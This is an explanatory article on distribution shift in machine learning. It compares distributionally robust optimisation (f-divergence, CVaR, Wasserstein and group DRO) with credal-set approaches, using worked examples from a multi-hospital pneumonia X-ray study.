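# Robust learning under distribution shift compared with credal and set-valued approaches

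## Changing data and sets of probability distributions

Distribution shift is a difference between the probability distribution of a machine-learning model's training data and that of the data it is used on. It is common because developers train on the data they can get, while users apply the model to other people, places and years. A source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a region or a year, is called a domain. Two families of methods deal with distribution shift by using a set of distributions instead of the single one used in ordinary training. Robust learning looks for the model with the best worst-case performance over the set. Credal approaches, which grew out of the theory of imprecise probability, use a convex set of distributions to describe how domains vary, and derive error bounds that hold for every distribution in the set. Some related methods leave the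 set open until someone has to make a decision, or give several candidate answers instead of one.

### A pneumonia detector in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained one neural network on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and another on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They scored each network by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The NIH network scored 0.750 on new NIH patients and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. The Mount Sinai network scored 0.802 on new Mount Sinai patients and 0.717 at NIH. On X-rays from a third system, in Indiana, neither network scored significantly lower than on new patients from its own training source,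 but the Indiana data held only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to rule out a real drop.

A network trained on pooled data from two sites reached an AUC of 0.931 on their joint test data, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. The joint score is higher because prevalence differs between the sites. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the X-rays were positive, compared with 1.2% at NIH, so ranking patients by hospital alone already gives an AUC of 0.861. To test whether networks learn this shortcut, Zech and colleagues drew training samples in which they set the prevalence at each site. With 5% at both, the network scored 0.739 on the two training sites and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the training sites and 0.641 in Indiana.

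Larger pretrained models have not removed the problem. Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift*, tested 15 of them on external mammography datasets and found that the AUC fell by 0.092 on average, both for breast density and for the radiologist's severity grade. For cancer status it rose by 0.017, but this figure is noisy because the datasets define cancer differently. It is hard to predict how well a model will perform at a new hospital. Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026), in *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, point out that this requires labelled cases from that hospital, which are rarely available. Their method ranks candidate models without such labels, but a ranking does not show how good the best candidate is.

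### Risk and the assumption behind ordinary training

Let *x* be an input (the X-ray), *y* the correct label, *h* a model and ℓ a loss function, which puts a number on each error. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of *h* under a distribution *P* is its expected loss:

R_P(h) = E_P[ ℓ(h(x), y) ].

With the simple loss, this is the error rate. AUC is a different measure because it compares pairs of patients. Nobody knows *P*, so the learner uses the average loss on the *n* training cases, called the empirical risk. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the model with the lowest empirical risk.

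The argument for ERM assumes that all cases, in training and in use, are drawn independently from the same distribution (the i.i.d. assumption). If that holds, and the class of models is not too rich, the gap between empirical risk and risk shrinks as *n* grows. But this is the risk under the training distribution. A million more NIH X-rays would give a more precise estimate of the error rate at NIH and leave the one at Mount Sinai as uncertain as before. Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, call this second kind of doubt generalisation uncertainty and write that collecting more data cannot reduce it. This is right about more data from the same source, but it seems too strong as stated, since data from Mount Sinai would reduce the uncertainty.

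### What can change

A joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways, P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y), and the usual names for distribution shifts depend on which factor changes. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) compares four of these shifts.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes but P(y | x) stays fixed. For example, a model is trained on younger patients and then used on older ones, for whom the same findings mean the same chance of disease. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) traces the notion to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira.

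Label shift is a change in P(y), the frequency of each label, while P(x | y) stays fixed. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a pneumonia detector from August, when 0.1% of patients are ill, that is still in use during a January outbreak. Many more patients now have pneumonia, but it looks the same on the X-ray.

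In concept shift, the relation P(y | x) changes. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors replacing the Sepsis-2 criteria, which were based on inflammation, with Sepsis-3, which is based on organ dysfunction. After the change, the same measurements could have a different label.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with real shifts, represents the data distribution as a mixture Σ q_d P_d, where P_d is the distribution of domain *d* and q_d is its share. A subpopulation shift changes the shares but leaves every P_d the same. One of the paper's classifiers, which identifies land use from satellite images, was right for 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa, so its overall accuracy falls as the African share grows. A new hospital is a harder case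 because its distribution need not be a mixture of the old ones.

Butler and colleagues write that in healthcare several components usually change together. The pneumonia data fit this pattern. Mount Sinai's patients were older than those at NIH (63 years on average against 47), far more of their X-rays were positive, and most of their images came from portable scanners used on inpatients. The software that extracted labels from Mount Sinai's reports also counted even a mention of possible pneumonia as a positive.

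The kinds of shift are also hard to tell apart. Suppose that 10% of patients in the training data have pneumonia, and that 80% of them cough, compared with 20% of the others. Overall, 26% cough. At a new clinic, where the data have no labels, 50% cough. If this is covariate shift, the chance of pneumonia is still 31% for patients who cough and 3% for those who don't, so the new prevalence is about 17%. If it is label shift, patients with and without pneumonia still cough at the same rates as before, so the new prevalence must be 50%. With neither assumption, any prevalence from 0 to 100% fits. Lipton and colleagues call correction for shift impossible without assumptions about what changes, and *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* finds that, in its setting, data alone cannot separate covariate shift from label shift.

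Developers who misidentify the kind of shift choose the wrong fix. In an invented case from Butler and colleagues, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital, and the investigators reweight the training cases to match the new inputs, a standard remedy for covariate shift. Reweighting does not help because the hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient. The investigators needed to calibrate the measurements instead. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, tested 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, training over 10,000 models, and found that existing methods make models more robust for subgroups under some types of subpopulation shift but not others. A developer who cannot predict the kind of shift can instead specify the set of distributions that seem possible and work with all of them.

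### Sets of distributions

In the simplest case, an X-ray is either positive or negative, so the probability *p* of a positive determines the whole distribution. The three hospital systems give a set of three distributions, with *p* equal to 0.010 (Indiana), 0.012 (NIH) and 0.342 (Mount Sinai).

A set of distributions is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. The three numbers do not form a convex set, since a clinic that draws half its patients from Indiana and half from Mount Sinai would have *p* = 0.176. Adding all mixtures gives the convex hull, here the interval from 0.010 to 0.342. An extreme point is a member that is not a mixture of other members. The interval's extreme points are 0.010 and 0.342, and the NIH value is a mixture of them with a weight of about 0.6% on Mount Sinai. With three outcomes, a convex set can be a polygon, whose extreme points are its corners,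 or it can have a curved edge.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of | P(A) − Q(A) |.

With two outcomes, this is the difference between the two values of *p*, so Indiana and Mount Sinai lie 0.332 apart. The diameter of a set is the largest such distance between two of its members, and the interval's diameter is also 0.332. The distance matters for learning because, if the loss lies between 0 and 1, any one model's risks under *P* and *Q* differ by at most TV(P, Q).

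For whole images this limit can be useless. Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from, and it was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. The probability that the network labels an image as NIH is therefore near 1 under one distribution and near 0 under the other, so their total variation distance is about 0.999, almost the maximum. Yet the pneumonia networks lost less than 0.1 of AUC when moved between the two hospital systems. Total variation includes every detectable difference between the images, even those unrelated to pneumonia, such as the metal marker a technician places in the corner.

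### Ambiguity sets and credal sets

Researchers in statistics and operations research began using such sets to protect decisions. In 1958 the economist Herbert Scarf worked out how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. His solution is the order that does best under the least favourable distribution with that mean and variance. A few years later the statistician Peter Huber studied estimates that stay reasonable when the assumed distribution is slightly wrong. His contamination set consists of all mixtures (1 − *c*)*P* + *cQ*, where *P* is a reference distribution, *Q* is arbitrary and *c* is a small weight. With the NIH value of 0.012 as the reference and *c* = 0.1, the values in the set range from about 0.011 to 0.111. This excludes Mount Sinai's value, which would require a *c* of about a third. Modern distributionally robust optimisation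 (DRO) builds on this work by choosing the model whose highest risk over a set of distributions, called the ambiguity set, is lowest.

Credal sets began as an account of belief. The standard references are the work of the philosopher Isaac Levi (1980) and the statistician Peter Walley (1991). In *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025) repeat the main motive, which is that a single probability cannot distinguish indifference from ignorance. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and someone who has never seen it may both give heads a probability of 50%. A credal set, which is a closed and convex set of distributions regarded as possible, can represent the difference between them. The first person's set gives a narrow interval of probabilities for heads around 0.5, while the second's may include everything from 0 to 1. An event's lower and upper probabilities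 are the lowest and highest probabilities assigned to it by distributions in the set, and a quantity's upper expectation is its highest expected value under any of those distributions.

Ambiguity sets and credal sets overlap heavily. Singh and colleagues use "credal set" both for the distributions within a fixed distance of the training data, as in DRO, and for the convex hull of several domains. The remaining differences are in shape and use. An ambiguity set may have any shape, and could consist of only the three hospital values. Caprio, Sultana and colleagues (2024), in *Credal Learning Theory*, require a closed convex set and use it to prove bounds on risk, assuming that the distribution behind the new data belongs to the set. Both approaches need some assumption of this kind, because a guarantee over a set does not extend to distributions outside it.

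### Other sets, and another robustness

The word "set" has two further uses in this literature. First, a model may give a set of class probabilities for a single input. For example, several networks may give estimates between 0.2 and 0.6 for the chance of pneumonia on one X-ray, and the user keeps the whole range. Chau and colleagues describe lower probabilities that researchers build from a collection of predictors in this way. Second, a model may give a set of labels, such as "pneumonia or oedema". A natural measure of such sets is their coverage, which is how often they contain the true label.

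Distribution shift, differences between models' predicted probabilities, and predictions that name several labels do not imply one another. Networks can give different predictions for an X-ray simply because training data were scarce, even without any shift. When a model gives one precise distribution, such as 55% pneumonia and 45% oedema, naming both may still be sensible. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) starts from a set of data distributions but usually produces one model that gives one label per patient.

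"Robust learning" is ambiguous too. It often means training against adversarial attacks, which are small alterations of individual inputs chosen to make the model fail. For each training case, the learner takes the highest loss that any permitted alteration can cause, and it minimises the average of these losses. The alterations change the pixels of an image but not the patients, their diseases or the prevalence. A model moved to another hospital instead receives unaltered images of different patients, and small changes to pixels cannot turn a population with 1% pneumonia into one with 34%. The two problems overlap when an ambiguity set contains the distributions that can be reached by moving every data point slightly. In general, though, success at one is weak evidence about the other. Koh and colleagues cite experiments in which models withstood artificial corruption of images but still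 failed on a different dataset.

### Conservatism and tightness

Complaints that a robust method is "too pessimistic" can refer to its set of distributions or to its mathematics. In the hospital example, suppose a missed pneumonia has a loss of 5 and a false alarm a loss of 1. At prevalence *p*, flagging no X-rays has risk 5*p* and flagging all of them has risk 1 − *p*. Over the interval from 0.010 to 0.342, the highest risks are 1.71 and 0.99 respectively, so a worst-case learner choosing between these two rules flags every X-ray. If the model then serves only clinics like Indiana's, its risk is 0.99 per X-ray, whereas flagging none would have had a risk of 0.05. The difference of 0.94 is conservatism, meaning performance given up to guard against distributions that do not occur. It comes from including Mount Sinai's prevalence in the set, so a better theorem would not remove it.

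A bound is tight or loose relative to a fixed set. The highest risk of flagging none over the interval is exactly 1.71. An analyst who knows only the rule's risk at Mount Sinai and the diameter of the set can add five times the diameter (five is the largest loss) to that risk and get a bound of 1.71 + 1.66 = 3.37. This bound is valid but loose, and a sharper argument could lower it to 1.71 but no further. Cutting the set to the range between Indiana and NIH would change the quantity being bounded. The highest risk would fall to 0.06, but that figure would not bound the risk at Mount Sinai.

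## Robust optimisation within a set distance of the training data

Scarf's stock problem used the set of all demand distributions with a given mean and variance. Very different distributions can share these two numbers, so the set includes some that a long sales record would rule out. In the 2010s, researchers turned to sets that contain every distribution within a chosen distance of the observed data (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, 2024).

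Let P̂ be the empirical distribution, which puts weight 1/*n* on each of the *n* training cases. For a measure of distance *D* and a radius *r*, the DRO problem is

min over h of [ max over Q with D(Q, P̂) ≤ r of R_Q(h) ].

The inner maximum is the worst-case risk of the model *h*. With *r* = 0 the set contains only P̂, and DRO becomes ERM. Training then goes as follows:

1. The developer chooses *D* and *r* and starts from some model.
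2. The training program computes the model's loss on every training case.
3. It finds the distribution within the radius that makes the average loss highest.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss under that distribution.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the worst-case risk stops falling.

If the loss is convex in the parameters, the worst-case risk is too, and the procedure can reach the best model. With a deep network, it may stop at a local solution. Some choices of the distance *D* allow step 3 only to change the weights of the training cases, while others also allow it to move the cases themselves.

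### Reweighting the training cases

Suppose *Q* gives training case *i* the weight q_i instead of 1/*n*, so that its weight changes by the factor t_i = n q_i. An f-divergence is the average of some function *f* of these factors:

D_f(Q, P̂) = (1/n) Σ f(t_i),

where *f* is convex and f(1) = 0. The choice f(t) = t log t − t + 1 gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence. Both are infinite if *Q* puts any weight on a point outside the training data. A KL or chi-squared set around P̂ therefore contains reweighted versions of the training data and nothing else. Total variation distance is also an f-divergence, and it does allow new points, but most papers exclude them by definition.

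For example, a model might have a loss of 0.1 on each of eight training X-rays from fixed scanners and 1.1 on each of two from portable scanners. Its average loss is 0.3. In the chi-squared set of radius 0.25, the worst distribution raises the weight of each portable image from 0.1 to 0.2 and lowers that of every other image to 0.075. The worst-case risk is 0.4 × 1.1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.5. This has the same effect as raising the share of portable scans from 20% to 40%, although the method uses only the losses and not the scanner type.

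With a hundred thousand cases, a direct search over all possible weights would be slow. The dual formula replaces it with a search over two numbers. One of them, λ, is a price for each unit of divergence, and the other, η, is a price that makes the weights add up to 1. Once these prices are fixed, the best factor for each case depends only on that case's loss ℓ_i, and the worst-case risk equals

min over λ ≥ 0 and η of [ λr + η + (λ/n) Σ f*((ℓ_i − η)/λ) ],

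where f*(s) is the maximum of st − f(t) over *t*. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use this formula and simplify it for a family of divergences that includes chi-squared. For the KL and chi-squared divergences one of the two numbers drops out:

KL: min over λ > 0 of [ λr + λ log( (1/n) Σ exp(ℓ_i/λ) ) ]

Chi-squared: min over η of [ √(1 + r) · √( (1/n) Σ (ℓ_i − η)₊² ) + η ],

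where (a)₊ is *a* if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In the X-ray example the chi-squared minimum lies at η = −0.5 and gives 0.5, as before. The formulas also show the worst-case weights. Under chi-squared they are proportional to (ℓ_i − η)₊, so they grow linearly with the loss, and cases with a loss below η get none. Under KL they are proportional to exp(ℓ_i/λ), which makes KL more sensitive to a few extreme losses. If the losses in the population have heavy tails, the worst-case risk over a KL set can be infinite while the one over a chi-squared set is finite.

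For small data sets, Duchi and Namkoong solve the dual with a convex solver. For larger ones, with roughly a thousand to a hundred thousand cases, they compute the worst-case weights q_i by bisection at every step and then take a descent step using the weighted gradient Σ q_i ∇ℓ_i. This is ordinary gradient descent, except that cases with higher losses get more weight. Training on small random batches is harder, because stochastic gradient methods are unstable when applied directly to the dual. According to Kuhn and colleagues, this instability prompted a series of specialised algorithms.

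Reweighting can represent subpopulation shift and label shift. In the pneumonia example, prevalence was 1.2% in the NIH data and 34.2% at Mount Sinai. If the two differed only in prevalence, the chi-squared divergence of Mount Sinai from NIH would be 0.33²/(0.012 × 0.988), or about 9.2. The divergence of NIH from Mount Sinai would be just 0.48, because data with many positives can be brought to a low prevalence by mild reweighting. The radius needed to cover a shift therefore depends on which distribution the training data came from.

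The data from the real hospitals are much further apart. Zech and colleagues' network recognised the source of almost every image, and its error rates alone imply that the chi-squared divergence of Mount Sinai from NIH is at least about 2,000. A set of that radius would also contain distributions that put all their weight on any 0.05% of NIH patients. No useful reweighting of the NIH images yields the Mount Sinai images, because the images themselves differ.

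Reweighting can imitate concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and labels, only where similar training inputs already have different labels. If each training image occurs once, reweighting cannot change its label, but it can give more weight to patients whose labels go against the usual pattern.

### The worst fraction of cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. It is also a worst-case risk. The set contains every distribution that multiplies the weight of a case by at most 1/α, and a distribution has this property exactly when it describes a subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the whole. The dual has one free number:

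CVaR_α = min over η of [ η + (1/(αn)) Σ (ℓ_i − η)₊ ].

With α = 0.5, the worst half of the ten X-rays consists of the two portable images and three of the others, so CVaR is (2 × 1.1 + 3 × 0.1)/5 = 0.5. The chi-squared set gives the same value, but the worst-case distribution is different because here five images have no weight. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) describes this worst case as trimming, which deletes the fraction 1 − α of the data with the lowest losses and rescales the rest.

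CVaR is the easiest of these criteria to interpret. A CVaR of 0.5 at α = 0.1 means that no subpopulation with at least a tenth of the cases has an average loss above 0.5, whether or not anybody has identified it. Unlike group DRO, CVaR does not need group labels for the training cases, but its set is larger because it includes subpopulations that correspond to no real group. In the NIH data, a pure label shift to Mount Sinai's prevalence would multiply the weight of positive cases by 28.5, so a developer would have to set α to 0.035 or lower to cover this shift.

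Duchi and Namkoong work out what happens as α falls in a simple mixture, where 90% of observations scatter around 0 and 10% around 1, with the same normally distributed noise. The task is to choose a number with a small squared distance to the observations. ERM chooses the overall mean, 0.1. As α approaches 0, the CVaR solution moves to 0.5, which minimises the larger of the two groups' average losses, even though the method doesn't use group membership. This result depends on the two groups having equal noise. If some labels are wrong, those cases may have the highest losses, and CVaR will give them extra weight. This could happen with the Mount Sinai labels, since the software counted mentions of possible pneumonia as positives.

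### Moving the training cases

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. If z = (x, y) denotes a case and ‖·‖ a norm that measures how far apart two cases are, then

W(Q, P̂) = min over transport plans of E ‖z − z′‖,

where a transport plan is a joint distribution of *z* and z′ with *Q* and P̂ as its margins. A Wasserstein set around the training data contains discrete and continuous distributions, including ones that share no point with the training data.

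Suppose a hospital installs monitors that read 0.05 units higher for every patient. This moves the distribution of cases by a Wasserstein distance of exactly 0.05. Unless some old and new readings coincide, the KL and chi-squared divergences between the two sets of readings are infinite. The sepsis model that failed because two hospitals used different monitors faced this kind of shift, which a Wasserstein set can represent.

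Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, derive the dual for such sets:

min over λ ≥ 0 of [ λr + (1/n) Σ sup over z of ( ℓ(z) − λ‖z − z_i‖ ) ].

Here "sup" is the least upper bound, which replaces "max" because a maximum may not exist. λ is now the penalty per unit of distance. For each training case, the formula takes the highest loss among nearby cases after subtracting the penalty for moving there. Adversarial training also moves each input to raise its loss, but it limits each case separately. A Wasserstein set has one shared limit for all cases, so some can move far while others stay where they are.

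For example, suppose a linear model predicts *y* from one reading *x* with the loss |2x − y|, and only *x* can move. With *r* = 0.05, the worst-case risk exceeds the average training loss by 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. One worst-case distribution moves every reading by 0.05 in the direction that increases its error. With ten training cases, moving only one of the readings by 0.5 in that direction gives the same risk.

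The worst case can also involve splitting the weight of one training case between different places. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that in some problems no distribution attains the worst-case risk. Take one training point at 0 and the loss max(0, *z* − 1). Moving a small weight *r*/*M* from 0 to a distant point *M* reaches the distance limit *r* and gives an expected loss of *r*(1 − 1/*M*), which approaches *r* as *M* grows but never reaches it. If the loss is *z*², the same move gives *rM*, which grows without limit, so the worst-case risk is infinite for every positive radius. Developers who use squared loss therefore need a version of the distance based on the square of how far the weight moves. Contamination sets have a similar problem when the loss is unbounded, because they allow a small weight to be placed anywhere. Chen and colleagues avoid it by confining that weight to a region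 that holds most of the data and bounding the rest separately.

The difficulty of computing the dual depends on the loss. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove that the dual becomes a finite convex program if the loss is the maximum of finitely many functions that are concave in *z* and the possible cases form a closed convex set. With linear pieces and suitable norms, it is a linear program. This covers the absolute error of a linear model. The loss of a deep network does not satisfy the condition in general, so an algorithm has to search for the worst *z* near each training case. It may miss the worst *z*, and the result can then be too low to serve as a bound. KL, chi-squared and CVaR avoid this difficulty for any kind of model, because their worst-case weights depend only on the *n* losses.

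Wasserstein sets are less suited to changes in prevalence. If Mount Sinai differed from NIH in prevalence alone, the Wasserstein distance between them would be 0.33 times the distance between positive and negative cases. A set of that radius would also contain distributions in which every case has moved by a third of the distance between the two classes. Reweighting describes a change in prevalence much better.

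### Links to variance, norm and gradient penalties

Many developers already add a penalty to the average training loss to discourage models that fit the training data too closely. DRO often amounts to such a penalty. For a chi-squared set, every distribution *Q* within radius *r* satisfies

R_Q(h) ≤ mean loss + √( r × variance of the loss ),

where the mean and variance are those of the training losses. This follows from a formula in Kuhn and colleagues' survey that expresses the chi-squared divergence through differences in means relative to the variance. The bound holds with equality as long as the weights that would attain it are not negative, which means that no loss lies more than 1/√r standard deviations below the mean. In the X-ray example the standard deviation is 0.4 and the lowest loss lies half a standard deviation below the mean. The worst-case risk is therefore exactly 0.3 +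 √r × 0.4 for every radius up to 4. Beyond that, the low-loss cases have no weight left to give up, and the variance formula exaggerates the risk. DRO also has a practical advantage over the penalty. For a convex loss the worst-case risk is convex in the parameters, whereas the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation need not be.

The penalty for a Wasserstein set depends on how steeply the loss changes when a case moves. Gao (2020) states in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that if the loss changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, the worst-case risk is at most the mean loss plus *rL*. Gao also states that the two are equal if cases can lie arbitrarily far away and the loss keeps its steepest slope *L* out to infinity. Pixel values have a fixed range, so for X-rays *rL* is in general only an upper bound on the penalty.

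For a linear model with absolute error, where only the inputs move, *L* is a norm of the coefficient vector. If the distance between inputs is Euclidean, the penalty is on the Euclidean length of the coefficients. If the distance is the largest change in any single feature, the penalty is on the sum of the absolute coefficients, as in the widely used lasso. In these cases DRO gives the same model as standard penalised regression, but it lets the developer interpret the penalty's strength as the average distance that the inputs may move.

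If the set instead uses the squared-distance version of the Wasserstein distance, and the gradient of the loss changes by at most *H* per unit of distance, Gao shows that the worst-case risk differs by at most Hr² from

mean loss + r × √( average squared size of the gradient of the loss ).

The gradient is with respect to the data, not the model's parameters, so for small radii robust training favours models whose loss changes little when the training inputs change slightly. This version depends on the slopes at the training cases, while *L* is the steepest slope anywhere.

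### What the worst-case risk guarantees

DRO's basic guarantee for distribution shift is that if the deployment distribution belongs to the set, the model's risk under it is at most the model's worst-case risk over the set. This follows from the definition of a maximum. The DRO solution has the lowest worst-case risk of all models in the class, so it has the smallest such bound. Even a model from an unfinished training run has a valid bound, provided that its computed worst-case risk is correct.

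A DRO model can have a low bound and still not beat the ERM model on the new distribution. Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge that their method need not do better than ERM for shifts other than the worst case. In one of their simulations, the labels followed a linear rule in five features, with 10% of the labels flipped. They trained models on 100 cases and tested them under rotated versions of the rule, leaving the distribution of the inputs unchanged. Without rotation, ERM had the lowest average loss. Under large rotations the order reversed, and the most robust model did best.

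Their sets came from a family of f-divergences in which *f* grows like t^k, so a smaller *k* penalises large weights less and makes the set larger. Chi-squared is the case *k* = 2. At the radius they used, the set around the unrotated distribution includes rotations up to about 39 degrees for *k* = 1.5, 25 degrees for *k* = 2, and less than 2 degrees for *k* = 4. The bound does not apply beyond these angles. The robust models had lower losses there probably because their predictions were more cautious, which reduces the loss when the rule has changed so much that most predictions are wrong.

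These approaches refer to a set around the true training distribution, which nobody knows. A KL or chi-squared set around P̂ contains only distributions on the *n* training cases, but future hospitals will treat other patients. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out that if the true training distribution has a density, a KL set around P̂ has probability 0 of containing that distribution. A guarantee for new patients therefore needs a second step, which relates the worst-case risk over the set around P̂ to the worst-case risk over the set around the true training distribution.

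Duchi and Namkoong supply this step for their family with *k* greater than 1 by comparing the DRO model's worst-case risk around the training distribution with the lowest achievable. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the gap shrinks at the usual statistical rate of 1/√n when *k* is 2 or more. When *k* = 1.5 it shrinks like n^(−1/3), so halving it takes about eight times as much data instead of four. They also prove that no method can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors. Protection against larger shifts needs more data because the worst-case risk depends on the upper tail of the losses, where there are few examples.

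### Guarantees when the distribution stays the same

Much of the theory of DRO instead assumes that the training and test distributions are identical and uses the set to account for the limited sample size. The set then only has to contain the training distribution, or work as well as if it did, so the radius can shrink as *n* grows. Duchi and Namkoong shrink an f-divergence radius in proportion to 1/*n* when the aim is good performance on the training distribution, and keep it fixed when the aim is protection against shift.

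With *r* = 2.71/*n*, the chi-squared worst-case risk of a fixed model is the mean loss plus 1.645 standard errors, the usual approximate 95% upper confidence limit. In the X-ray example, if the proportions of the losses stay as they were, this limit is 0.321 for 1,000 cases and 0.302 for 100,000. With a fixed radius of 0.25, the worst-case risk is 0.5 at either sample size. The confidence limit works even though the set around the data does not contain the training distribution. Kuhn and colleagues report that, for KL with its arguments reversed, a radius of order 1/*n* gives the least conservative confidence bound in large samples, and that similar results hold for a broader class of f-divergences.

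For Wasserstein sets, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn choose the radius so that the set contains the whole training distribution with probability 1 − β. They assume independent training cases and a distribution whose tails fall off at least exponentially. For data with *m* dimensions (*m* ≠ 2) and a large enough sample, a sufficient radius is

r_n = ( log(c₁/β) / (c₂ n) )^(1/max(m, 2)),

where c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on *m* and the tails. With probability at least 1 − β, the DRO model's risk under the training distribution is then no higher than its worst-case risk. This holds at any sample size, whereas the confidence bounds for f-divergences hold only in the limit.

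The formula's weakness is that the data needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, m. Halving the radius takes 2^m times as much data, which is 1,024 times as much for ten dimensions and about 10³⁰ times as much for a hundred. An X-ray has many thousands of dimensions, one for each pixel. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn call the formula too conservative for practice and recommend setting the radius by cross-validation or by resampling the data. One reason they give is that the worst-case risk can be a valid bound even when the set does not contain the training distribution.

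Gao recounts that Blanchet and colleagues later built on this observation by requiring the set to contain only some distribution for which the truly best model is also the best, not necessarily the true distribution itself. A radius of order 1/√n is then enough, but their result holds only as *n* goes to infinity with the dimension fixed. Other researchers obtained the same rate at finite sample sizes for certain linear models.

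Gao extends it to general losses. He proves that with a radius of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, the following holds with high probability for all models in the class at once:

risk under the training distribution ≤ worst-case risk + remainder,

where the remainder is of order 1/*n*, again up to logarithmic factors. The argument does not try to fit the training distribution into the set. Instead, it shows that the gap between a model's average training loss and its true risk is small when the loss changes slowly with the data. The Wasserstein penalty measures this rate of change, so a small radius suffices to cover the gap.

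The result requires the data to have light tails. Bounded data always meet this condition for the basic Wasserstein distance, but the squared-distance version has a stricter requirement. The loss must satisfy the slope or smoothness conditions from the penalty results. The class of models must also not be too rich, and this condition can make the result depend on dimension again. In Gao's simplest version, the radius is of order √(d/n), where *d* is the number of model parameters, so the result is of little use for a network with more parameters than training cases. A finer measure of the richness of the class reduces the dependence on dimension and sometimes removes it.

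These shrinking radii do not protect against a move to another hospital. By the triangle inequality, the Wasserstein distance from the training sample to the new distribution is at most the distance from the sample to the training distribution plus the distance from the training distribution to the new one. A radius of r_n + δ therefore covers, with probability at least 1 − β, every distribution within δ of the training distribution. More NIH X-rays would reduce r_n, but they would not reduce the δ needed to cover Mount Sinai's distribution.

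## Robust training across known groups and domains

If a developer has labelled data from several hospitals, the differences between the hospitals show some of the ways data can change, so the developer does not have to describe future shifts by a radius alone. Group DRO uses these differences by training against all mixtures of known groups. A group can be a whole domain, such as a hospital, or a part of the data where errors are likely, such as pneumonia patients with portable scans.

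### All mixtures of the groups

Let P_1, …, P_m be the distributions of the groups. The ambiguity set contains every mixture Σ q_g P_g whose weights q_g are non-negative and add up to 1, so it covers every subpopulation shift among these groups. The set is infinite, but the highest risk over it always occurs at a single group:

R_{Σ q_g P_g}(h) = Σ q_g R_{P_g}(h), because expected loss is linear in the distribution;

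Σ q_g R_{P_g}(h) ≤ max over g of R_{P_g}(h), because no average exceeds its largest term.

Putting all the weight on the worst group gives equality. Group DRO therefore solves

min over h of [ max over g of R_{P_g}(h) ].

The mixtures form a closed, convex set, so they are a credal set, and its extreme points are all among the *m* groups. Leaving out a group that is a mixture of other groups does not change the worst-case risk.

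In the earlier example of ten X-rays, the model had a loss of 0.1 on each of the eight fixed-scanner images and 1.1 on each of the two portable ones. If the scanner types are the groups, the worst-case risk is 1.1. A chi-squared set reaches this value only at a radius of 4, where it also contains the distributions that put all their weight on any other two images. Group DRO's set contains only mixtures of the two groups, which form a line segment. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) describes group DRO's set as wider than the usual divergence sets but with fewer degrees of freedom, which keeps implausible distributions out. The developer has to know the group of every training case, but the finished model does not need this information.

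### The training algorithm

Sagawa and colleagues train the model and the group weights together. The weights start out equal, and each step of training goes as follows:

1. The program picks a group *g* at random, with equal probability for every group, and draws a case from it.
2. It computes the model's loss ℓ on this case and multiplies the group's weight q_g by exp(η_q ℓ), where η_q is a step size.
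3. It rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. It moves the model's parameters a small step against the gradient of ℓ, multiplied by q_g.

With η_q = 0.1 and the losses from the X-ray example, one draw from each group raises the weight of the portable scans from 0.5 to 0.525. If the losses stayed the same, the weight would be 0.73 after ten draws from each group and 0.99 after fifty. In practice, the loss on portable scans falls as their weight grows. The ratio of the two weights stops changing only when the groups have equal losses.

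An earlier algorithm put all the weight on whichever group had the highest average loss at each iteration, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. They update the weights gradually instead, and prove an upper bound on the expected error when the loss is bounded and convex. The bound falls in proportion to 1/√T after *T* steps, so halving it takes four times as many steps. It also grows roughly in proportion to the number of groups. The proof does not cover deep networks. The extra computation for the gradual updates takes less than 5% of the running time.

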